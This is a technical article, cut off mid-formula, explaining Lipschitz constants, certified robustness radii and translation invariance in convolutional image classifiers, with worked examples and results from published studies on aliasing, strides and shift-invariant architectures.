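# Lipschitz smoothness and stability in convolutional neural networks

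## What it means for a network to be stable

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. When used as a classifier, it gives an image a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. The network is stable if these scores change little when the image changes slightly. The usual measure of stability is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function magnifies a change in its input. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the constant to an inequality that the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down in 1864 while working on Fourier series. The constant became a concern for people who build image classifiers after 2013, when researchers found that an accurate network's predictions could change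 after an alteration no viewer would notice.

A network can label nearly all of its test images correctly and still fail on an image that looks identical to one of them, because accuracy is an average over the images that someone happened to collect. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, consists of 3,072 numbers. It can therefore be changed in 3,072 independent directions, but the test set contains only the unchanged version. Adding random noise seldom exposes these failures either. Brau and colleagues observe that harmful perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. Showing that a network is stable therefore requires a bound that covers every nearby image.

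### What the layers do

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. A common filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in all three colour channels, so it has 27 weights, and a layer with 64 such filters produces 64 feature maps. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the map is half as wide and half as high as its input. Pooling also shrinks a map by replacing each small window of values with its maximum or average.

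The network applies a nonlinear function between convolutions, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. After several rounds of convolution and nonlinearity, a final layer combines the resulting values into class scores.

### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies, for every pair of inputs x and y,

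‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses this definition.

A function of one variable shows most of what matters:

f(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) + 3.5 · max(0, x − 1) − 3.5 · max(0, x − 1.2).

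A small ReLU network with three hidden units can compute a function that is flat to the left of 0, then rises with slope 0.5 up to x = 1, slope 4 between 1 and 1.2, and slope 0.5 after that. Its Lipschitz constant is 4, the steepest slope anywhere, even though the function rises by only 0.85 per unit on average between 0 and 2. The local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but only over pairs of inputs in a neighbourhood of one input. On the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 it is 0.5, so testing the function only there would not reveal the steep section. The slope at 0.95 is also 0.5, but a step of 0.25 to the right from there crosses the whole steep section and raises the output by 0.825, rather than the 0.125 that the slope at 0.95 would predict.

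A real network has thousands of inputs and several outputs, so the Jacobian matrix replaces the slope. It holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every input at a given image. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network stretches an infinitesimal change to that image. The Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, which Scaman and Virmaux take from Rademacher's theorem. Along a straight line from x to y, each tiny step changes the output by at most the local Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest norm on the line times the distance from x to y. A small enough step from the point with the largest norm, in the direction the network stretches most, changes the output by a factor as close to that norm as one likes. The argument requires the line to stay inside the region under study, so Luo, McDermott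 and O'Riordan (2026) state the equality for convex domains in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A ball around one image is convex, so the local constant on that ball is the largest Jacobian norm inside it.

ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope is undefined. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) handle this with the generalised Jacobian, which at a corner consists of all weighted averages of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. A weighted average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest among them, so corners never raise the maximum and can be ignored. *LipBaB* (2021) draws the same conclusion. Software can still compute the wrong slope at a corner. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns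 a slope of 2 at x = 0, where the true slope is 1. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights of measure zero, which in practice means almost never.

### A finite constant can still be enormous

Continuity, a finite Lipschitz constant and a small Lipschitz constant are different properties, though people often confuse them. A continuous function has no jumps, but it can change arbitrarily fast. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without bound near 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there. The function 1000x has a finite constant, 1000, but it turns a change of 0.01 in the input into a change of 10 in the output.

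Ordinary convolutional networks are continuous and have a finite Lipschitz constant whatever their weights, because they chain together finitely many layers that each have a finite constant. Convolution is linear apart from a bias, which cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so a matrix can represent it. For 64 filters applied to a CIFAR-10 image, with padding at the edges, that matrix has 65,536 rows and 3,072 columns. Nearly all of its roughly 200 million entries are zeros, and the rest repeat the same 1,728 weights. The matrix's largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and is therefore the layer's Lipschitz constant, or gain. ReLU has a gain of 1, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. Max pooling over windows that do not overlap also has a gain of 1.

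Attention layers in transformers are the well-known exception. They multiply functions of the input by one another, and Luo and colleagues explain that the layers' sensitivity grows with the size of the input, without a global limit.

The argument for convolutional networks does not imply that their Lipschitz constant L is small. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled images, without directly controlling L. The smallest possible constant is not desirable in itself, because a network that gives every image the same scores has L = 0 but cannot distinguish between images.

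The vocabulary is a trap here. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call "smoothness" a vague catch-all, and they use "Lipschitz smoothness" for a bound on how fast the output varies with the input. Texts on optimisation use "L-smooth" for something else, namely a function whose gradient is Lipschitz:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

L-smoothness limits how fast a function's slope changes, but not how large the slope can be. The function x² is L-smooth with L = 2, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope grows without bound. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it is not L-smooth for any L because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. ReLU networks resemble |x| in this respect. Optimisation texts also tend to treat the network's weights as the variable, whereas stability here concerns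 changes in the image.

### Adversarial perturbations and the meaning of "small"

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen by optimisation to alter the network's output as much as possible. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the resulting images, called adversarial examples, as similar to the original, for instance under some distance metric, but changing the model's prediction. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives an exact condition for the Euclidean case, which is that the perturbation is shorter than some fixed length c and the true class no longer has the highest score once it is added. Mathematically, the perturbation is the worst noise of a given size and requires no attacker, though researchers speak of attacks.

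The size of a change to an input depends on how distance is measured. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps. Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one step is a Euclidean change of √3072 / 255, or about 0.22, which is almost the same as raising a single value by 55 steps. Under the maximum norm, which records only the largest change to any one value, the second change is 55 times as large as the first. A Lipschitz constant is therefore specific to the distances used for inputs and outputs, as is any guarantee based on it.

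None of the common distances matches how people perceive differences between images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift is a large change under these norms even though people barely notice it, and that erasing a few important edges can alter what people see while the norm stays small. For example, shifting a checkerboard of single black and white pixels by one pixel flips every value. For a 32×32 color image with values from 0 to 1, this is a Euclidean distance of 55.4, the largest possible between two such images. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits the effect of faint changes to pixel values but guarantees little about shifts or rotations.

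### From margin to certified radius

With a distance fixed, the Lipschitz constant yields a guarantee for an individual image. Let F be the vector of class scores, taken before the softmax step that converts scores into probabilities, and let class y have the highest. (The predicted label itself jumps from one class to another and so cannot be Lipschitz, which is why the argument uses the scores.) The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Add a perturbation δ to the image, and write v for the resulting change in the score vector. By the definition of L,

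‖v‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

For a rival class j to draw level, its score must gain on that of class y by at least M, which means v_j − v_y ≥ M. The difference v_j − v_y is the dot product of v with a vector that has +1 in position j, −1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gain is at most √2 · ‖v‖, and hence at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. No rival can catch up as long as

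‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, the distance within which the predicted class provably does not change. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove the bound in this form. The √2 arises because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the leading score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, a movement of length M/√2. A linear two-class scorer whose scores move this way attains the bound, so no better constant holds for all networks.

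Suppose the top scores are 7.0 and 4.2 and the network's Lipschitz constant is 4. The margin is 2.8 and the radius is 2.8 / (1.414 × 4), or about 0.49. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by two steps out of 255 moves the image a distance of 0.43, so no change of up to two steps per value can alter the prediction. Changing every value by three steps moves it 0.65, which the guarantee does not cover. If the Lipschitz constant were 40, the radius would shrink to 0.049, too small to cover even a one-step change to every value.

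For the maximum norm, the √2 becomes 2, because each of the two scores can then move by the full L · ‖δ‖. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) gives the general formula for this family of norms. To tighten the Euclidean bound, one can replace √2 · L with the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two particular scores, which is never larger and often smaller. A local constant can also replace L, provided the radius stays within the ball on which that constant holds. In the one-variable example, the slope of 0.5 near x = 0.95 can't be used to certify stability past x = 1.

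The certificate covers stability only. If the network has mislabelled the image, the same formula guarantees that it mislabels everything within the radius too.

### A margin without L

The margin indicates how far an input can move before its prediction changes only when it is considered relative to the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every score, the margin and L ten times larger, but it changes neither the predictions nor the perturbations that can overturn them.

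Brau and colleagues plot the behavior of two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The first is a conventionally trained ResNet-56, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers. Its margin is 10.2, which after softmax makes the winning class about 27,000 times as probable as the runner-up. That margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, roughly a third of the distance produced by changing every pixel value by one step. By the formula above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100 or so. The second network has a constant of at most 1 by construction. Its certified radius is about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails, even though that radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, about a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

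Computing L for the trained network is hard. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate it for the maximum norm or the norm that sums absolute values. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats exact computation of the local constant as possible only for very small networks and aims for guaranteed upper bounds for larger ones.

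A certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Searching for the steepest gradient gives only a lower bound, because the search may miss a steeper point, and dividing the margin by too small an L gives a radius that is too large. An upper bound gives a safe radius, but one that may be too small to be useful if the bound is far above the true constant.

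## What convolution guarantees about shifts, and what it leaves free

Convolution provides one kind of stability without requiring a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. If a pattern moves across an image, the feature map moves with it, whatever the weights are. This does not guarantee that the whole network's output stays the same when the pattern moves, nor does it limit how strongly the output reacts to other small changes.

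### Covariance and invariance

Take a one-dimensional signal x with d values, and let T shift it by s positions, so that (Tx)(n) = x(n − s). Values that leave at one end re-enter at the other, which makes this a circular shift. A filter w turns x into the feature map (w * x)(n) = Σₖ w(k) · x(n + k). Applied to the shifted signal, the same filter gives

(w * Tx)(n) = Σₖ w(k) · x(n + k − s) = (w * x)(n − s) = (T(w * x))(n).

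Shifting an input and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting the output. This property is called translation covariance, or equivariance in many papers. Adding the same bias at every position preserves it, and so does ReLU, because it acts on each value separately. A stack of such layers is therefore also covariant.

Global average pooling replaces a whole feature map y with its mean. A circular shift only reorders the values of y, so

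(1/d) Σₙ y(n − s) = (1/d) Σₙ y(n),

and the output is translation invariant. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, prove both steps for any convolutional network that skips no positions. The proof makes no assumption about the training data, so it holds for random noise as well as for photographs.

Without the pooling step, covariance does not keep the scores fixed. VGG-16, an older but still widely used network, passes its last feature map to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained several networks on 50-pixel-wide objects at the left edge of a 224-pixel-wide black canvas, then tested them on the same objects elsewhere. Starting from random weights, VGG-16 and the similar AlexNet did no better than chance. With global average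 pooling added, VGG-16 reached 98%.

Networks can also learn some invariance that their architecture lacks. Every network in the study did better at unfamiliar positions if it had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. But further training can weaken this learned invariance. Networks that recognised rendered 3D objects across the whole canvas with at least 95% accuracy fell to about 80% on average after more training with the objects in one place.

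### The weights can have any size

Covariance fixes the form of a layer's matrix, whose rows all hold the same weights, moved along by one position each time. It does not fix how large those weights are. The function

f(x) = c · mean(ReLU(w * x + b))

is exactly invariant to circular shifts for every number c, and its Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to the size of c. Consider a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, with a filter that consists of a single weight of 1 and no bias. Raising all 50,176 pixels by a small amount t raises f by c · t and moves the image a distance of √50,176 · t, or 224t. No other change of that length has a larger effect, so L = c / 224. Setting c to 224 gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, and setting it to 224,000 gives 1,000.

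Shift invariance leaves a function's slope unconstrained in almost every direction. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Sliding the image sideways and up and down by fractions of a pixel traces out a two-dimensional surface in that space. An invariant function is constant on that surface, so its slope at the image must be zero in two directions but can be anything in the other 150,526. Invariance to whole-pixel shifts is weaker still, because it makes the function equal at up to 50,176 separate points without limiting the slope at any of them.

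If a network f is invariant to shifts, it is as sensitive to changes in a shifted image as it is to the same changes, unshifted, in the original. Suppose that adding δ to an image x changes the prediction. For any shift T, f(Tx + Tδ) = f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), so adding the shifted perturbation to the shifted image changes the prediction in the same way.

Conversely, a small Lipschitz constant does not make a function invariant to shifts. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide vertical stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value, as with the checkerboard described earlier. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with values of 0 and 1, this shift moves the image a distance of 224, so a function with L = 1 may change by as much as 224. One such function adds up the pixels in the odd-numbered columns, subtracts those in the even-numbered columns and divides by 224. The shift changes its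 value from 112 to −112.

Very simple functions of a 224 by 224 greyscale image cover all four combinations:

| Function | Invariant to circular shifts? | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | Yes | 0.0045 |
| 224,000 times the mean | Yes | 1,000 |
| Value of the top-left pixel | No | 1 |
| 1,000 times the top-left pixel | No | 1,000 |

The factor of 224,000 could be dismissed as a choice of units, since rescaling the scores doesn't change the predictions. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives a case where requiring invariance moves the decision boundary itself, which rescaling cannot do.

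Singla and colleagues consider a problem with two classes of one image each, a white dot of value 1 and a black dot of value −1, both on a background of 0. The two images are a distance of 2 apart, so a linear classifier can place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. They prove that if the classifier must also put every shifted copy of a dot in the same class as the original, the best linear boundary depends only on the mean of the pixels. This is because a linear classifier applies the same weights to every shifted copy, and the margin is widest only when those weights are equal. The white dot's image has a mean of 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. Subtracting 1/d from every pixel brings the mean to 0, which is the boundary, and this perturbation has length √d · (1/d) = 1/√d. The distance to the boundary therefore falls from 1 to 0.031 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and to 0.0045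 for one of 224 by 224.

Singla and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling has the same boundary. When they trained finite networks on the two dots, the fully connected one failed at a distance close to 1 and the convolutional one at roughly 1/√d. So a network's output can stay the same under every shift of the dot and still change when each pixel darkens by an invisible amount.

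### How a stride breaks the shift guarantee

The proofs above assume a stride of 1, meaning that the filter is applied at every position. Most networks use larger strides to save memory and computation. A layer with a stride of 2 outputs only every second value that a layer with a stride of 1 would produce. Skipping the others is known as subsampling, and it breaks the guarantee.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with the signal

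0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max pooling over windows of two, moved one position at a time, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values leaves 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one position, so does the pooled map, but the sampling positions stay fixed, so the sampled values become 1, 1, 1, 1. Their average rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling no longer removes the effect of the shift.

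Let S be the sum of the pooled values before subsampling, and let A be their alternating sum, the first minus the second plus the third and so on. The values in odd-numbered places add up to (S + A)/2 and the others to (S − A)/2, so the two totals differ unless A is zero. Here S = 6 and A = −2, which gives totals of 2 and 4.

A measures how much of the finest possible pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, the map contains. Keeping every second value turns that pattern into a constant, either all +1 or all −1 depending on where the sampling starts, so it can no longer be distinguished from uniform brightness. This is aliasing, which also makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films. Under the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to avoid aliasing.

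Subsampling also makes it less obvious what covariance should mean. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the signal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 outputs 1, 3, 5. If the signal is shifted by one position, the output becomes 2, 4, 6, which no whole-number shift of the first output can produce. The output would have to move by half a position. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) handles such shifts by defining covariance through the continuous curve that passes through the samples and has no frequencies too high for the grid. A shift by any fraction of a position then means moving the curve by that amount and sampling it again.

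An exact guarantee still holds when the image shifts by a multiple of the stride, because the layer then samples the same values as before. When several layers have strides, the shift must be a multiple of their product. Few shifts qualify in practice. The VGG network that Zhang studied on CIFAR-10 halves the resolution of its maps five times, so it is exactly invariant only to circular shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, which is the full width of a CIFAR-10 image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a combined subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers only one translation in 3,600.

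### One-pixel shifts in trained networks

Training could in principle make up for what strides destroy. To find out whether it does, Azulay and Weiss took networks that other people had already trained on ImageNet, changed each of 1,000 random photographs by a single pixel, and counted how often the top prediction changed. They did this in four ways:

- **Crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and repeated this with the square moved by one pixel diagonally.
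- **Black frame.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random in a black image of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
- **Filled frame.** They did the same but replaced the black area with a smooth continuation of the photograph's colours.
- **Resize.** They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

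The rate depended on the network and the protocol, and reached up to about 30%. Three networks from the PyTorch library changed their top prediction for 6% to 7% of images under the crop protocol and for 18% to 20% with the black frame. A version of ResNet-50 from another library, Keras, changed its top prediction for 14% and 29%, respectively. These are average rates, because every image received the same kind of one-pixel change and nobody searched for a damaging shift. An adversary who can choose among several shifts will change at least as many predictions.

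Small photographs in black frames are unusual inputs, which accounts for part of the higher rates. When the embedded photograph nearly filled the frame, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of predictions. But errors persisted under the crop protocol too, which imitates the randomly positioned crops used to train these networks. Azulay and Weiss compared each photograph with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, measured by a network's internal features. The rate was near zero for photographs with close neighbours and approached 30% for those without.

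Their explanation is that a network can reach zero training error by becoming invariant only for images like those it trained on. ImageNet photographs resemble one another more than their number suggests. Nearly every picture in the Tibetan terrier category, for instance, is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. This learned invariance weakens as images become less typical, unlike invariance guaranteed by the architecture, which holds for any input.

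Sensitivity to shifts also grows with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions made from early layers and a larger share of those made from later layers.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Zhang fitted this into existing networks by splitting max pooling into a max operation with a stride of 1 and a subsampling step, and inserting a blur between them. A strided convolution becomes a convolution with a stride of 1, followed by ReLU, a blur, and subsampling.

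On the example signal, a blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns the pooled map into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Sampling every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 from one starting point and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 from the other. The two sets of samples still differ, but both average 0.75. The blur removes the alternating pattern completely because ¼ − ½ + ¼ = 0.

The usual measure of such repairs is consistency, the share of images that keep the same predicted class when shifted at random. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted examples, a blur five pixels wide raised consistency from 88.1% to 96.3%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, blurring raised consistency by 2.1 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, although Zhang had expected that removing detail might reduce accuracy.

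Blurring before subsampling is a complete remedy for linear systems, but a network also contains ReLUs. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single spike, blurred by the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Sampling every second value produces 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the spike and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the neighbouring position. Both add up to 8. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first set becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so global averaging gives two different results. A wider or better blur does not solve this. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, explain that the two sets of samples always differ somewhere and ReLU can affect them differently.

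Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks with their own protocols and found a fairly small improvement. A one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions for small embedded photographs, and up to 20% for atypical images under the crop protocol.

Sundaramoorthi and Wang prove a weaker property for networks that subsample but build their filters from smooth Gaussian curves. They call it translation insensitivity:

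|F(Tx) − F(x)| ≤ C · |s|,

where s is the size of the shift. This is a Lipschitz condition with the shift distance in place of the distance between images. For a single layer, their constant C is proportional to the largest weight, the largest pixel value and the number of pixels. So once a network subsamples, even this bound on its response to shifts depends on the size of its weights, which exact invariance did not.

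The original proof holds again if the strides are removed. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without strides on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as its strided counterpart, at roughly 80%. They did not consider this approach feasible for larger images, because the maps stay at full size in every layer.

### Repairs with an exact guarantee

Chaman and Dokmanić keep the strides but change which values the layer retains. Subsampling a two-dimensional map by 2 can keep any of four grids, and a shift moves the same values from one grid to another. A conventional layer always keeps the same grid, whereas their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid whose values have the largest norm. In the one-dimensional example, the two candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The layer picks the second both before and after the signal shifts.

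With global average pooling at the end and edges that wrap around, the network is exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, even before training. On ImageNet, the method raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The choice of grid is ambiguous when two grids have equal norms, but this affected at most ten of 50,000 validation images in any of the variants.

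When the two grids nearly tie, a small input change can make the layer switch grids and its output jump, which consistency scores don't capture. For the values 2, 1.4, 0, 1.4, the squares on one grid add up to 4 and on the other to 3.92, so the layer keeps 2 and 0, with an average of 1. If both values of 1.4 rise to 1.42, the layer keeps the other grid, with an average of 1.42. The input has changed by 0.028 in Euclidean distance and the output by 0.42. Closer to the tie, an arbitrarily small input change produces a jump of about the same size. The layer is therefore discontinuous and has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the network that contains it is perfectly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts.

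In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) anchor the sampling to the image content in another way. Their layer summarises a feature map by its overlap with a family of smooth, bell-shaped waves centred on the map's maximum, so the waves move with the image. They prove exact invariance to circular shifts and measure 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated handwritten digits. Here, too, the centre can jump when two maxima are nearly equal.

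A camera's movement rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and colleagues extended the guarantee from whole-pixel to fractional shifts by eliminating aliasing from the nonlinearities as well as the strides. The corner in ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no grid is fine enough to represent its output, but squaring a signal only doubles its highest frequency. They therefore replaced the activation function with a polynomial of degree 2, applied it on a finer grid, filtered out the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and returned to that grid. They also had to change the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and this change caused most of the loss in accuracy.

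Their ImageNet comparison used ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network:

| | Unmodified | Adaptive polyphase sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.8% | 99.998% | 100% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.0% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Accuracy under the worst shift on a half-pixel grid | 73.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Training time | 84 hours | 93 hours | 418 hours |

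The alias-free network is about one point less accurate and takes five times as long to train. Its activation also lacks ReLU's gain of 1, because it includes a squared term whose slope grows with the input. An exact guarantee about shifts can therefore make it harder to bound sensitivity in general.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, applied the approach to vision transformers. They found that polynomial activations hurt performance too much in these models, so they kept a standard activation, and the guarantee is no longer exact. Consistency was about 99% for both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, with accuracy within 0.2 points of the original.

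For older networks, the largest gain may come from changing the final layers. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) added global average pooling to a pretrained VGG-16 and tested it on 160 ImageNet categories with shifts of up to 50 pixels. The average accuracy lost to shifting fell from 0.09 to 0.05 in a version that pools after several stages. A simpler version that pools only at the end lost 0.06, but its average accuracy was higher, at 66.4% against 63.6%, and it had only 82,080 weights left to train instead of 5.2 million. Neither version is exactly invariant, because the strides remain. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell as the digit moved, with a period equal to the width of the pooling window.

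### Shifts that bring new pixels into view

The exact guarantees all concern circular shifts. When a real camera turns slightly, a column of pixels disappears on one side and a new one appears on the other. No architecture can guarantee the same output in general, since the object may leave the frame. Michaeli and colleagues point out that circular shifts are realistic in a few settings, such as an object on a uniform background or a panoramic camera. In other settings the theorems do not apply, and any benefit has to be measured. On CIFAR-10, Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 was 100% consistent under circular shifts but 95.1% consistent with ordinary zero padding and shifted crops. A network with a five-pixel blur and no adaptive sampling scored the same 95.1%.

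Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested realistic one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object stays fully in view. The networks they tested included two transformers trained on very large image collections, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. For each photograph, they used the network's internal representation to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the match. The match changed for about 40% of photographs with either transformer and about 10% with the alias-free ConvNeXt. This test is demanding because the candidates are all alike. The predicted class was more stable. An adversary choosing the shift could change it for 6.5% of photographs with DINOv2 and 2.7% with the alias-free network.

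Their own repair leaves the network untouched. It gives every possible crop of the image a score that depends only on the pixels inside it, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. After a small shift, most of the same crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. For an image n pixels wide and crops k pixels wide, Shifman and Weiss prove that an adversary who may shift the image by up to Δ pixels fails with a probability of at least

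((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

The proof assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 256, k = 150 and Δ = 1, the bound is (105/109)², or 93%. Smaller crops raise the bound but remove more of the picture. On DINOv2, the method raised the share of photographs that passed the nearest-image test from 62% to 95%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

### Changes that are not shifts

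Zhang has the clearest evidence that a repair for shifts can also help with other changes. ImageNet-P is a set of short clips, each of which alters one photograph step by step with noise, blur, simulated weather or small geometric changes. An ordinary ResNet-50 changed its prediction on 7.9% of consecutive frame pairs, and the five-pixel blur reduced this to 6.9%. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, the same five-pixel blur reduced the error rate from 60.6% to 58.1%. The gains were larger for corruptions with fine detail, such as noise and pixelation, as one would expect from a blur. These results are averages over changes fixed in advance, and Zhang left adversarial perturbations to future work.

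The other repairs offer less. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down and found that adaptive sampling remained 100% consistent under shifts, but its accuracy was only 44.8%, about the same as the 45.0% of a conventional network trained with shifted examples. Michaeli and colleagues also used corrupted photographs, but they did so to check that invariance to shifts persisted. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested rotations as a control, expecting no benefit from global average pooling. All of their networks lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew to 20 degrees.

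Singla and colleagues found evidence that greater shift invariance can make networks less robust to adversarial perturbations. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single convolutional layer on handwritten digits and varied only the amount of circular padding. Consistency under shifts was 18% with no padding, where the filter covers the whole image and the network is an ordinary fully connected one, and 98% with the most padding. The more invariant networks were less accurate under attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent and the most robust of the convolutional networks they compared, though it differs from the others in many respects besides invariance.

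The effect of shift invariance on robustness depends on the data. Singla and colleagues also built artificial classes out of 50 random, mutually perpendicular signals. Adversarial perturbations had an average length of 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. With classes made of sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network had the longer perturbations, averaging 0.272 against 0.129 for the fully connected one. The shifted copies of a single random signal can span the whole space, but a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so its shifted copies add no new dimensions to the class.

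## How layers multiply a small change

A change to an image passes through a network one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the size of the change by at most a fixed factor, called its gain, so the product of the gains is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity. For a convolution, the gain can be computed from the Fourier transform of the filter.

### The gain of a convolution

Take a one-dimensional signal that wraps around at the ends, and feed the filter w a pure wave, x(n) = e^(iωn), where ω sets how fast the wave oscillates. The output is

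(w * x)(n) = Σₖ w(k) · e^(iω(n + k)) = ŵ(ω) · e^(iωn), with ŵ(ω) = Σₖ w(k) · e^(iωk).

A convolutional filter turns a wave of frequency ω into the same wave multiplied by ŵ(ω), the filter's Fourier transform at that frequency. Every signal is a sum of such waves, and because the waves are perpendicular to one another, the signal's squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. The filter stretches each wave by |ŵ(ω)|, so it can't stretch any signal by more than the largest of these factors. A signal made only of the most-stretched wave reaches that limit, so the filter's gain is the largest value of |ŵ(ω)|.

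For the filter (−1, 2, −1), the transform is

ŵ(ω) = 2 − e^(iω) − e^(−iω) = 2 − 2 cos ω,

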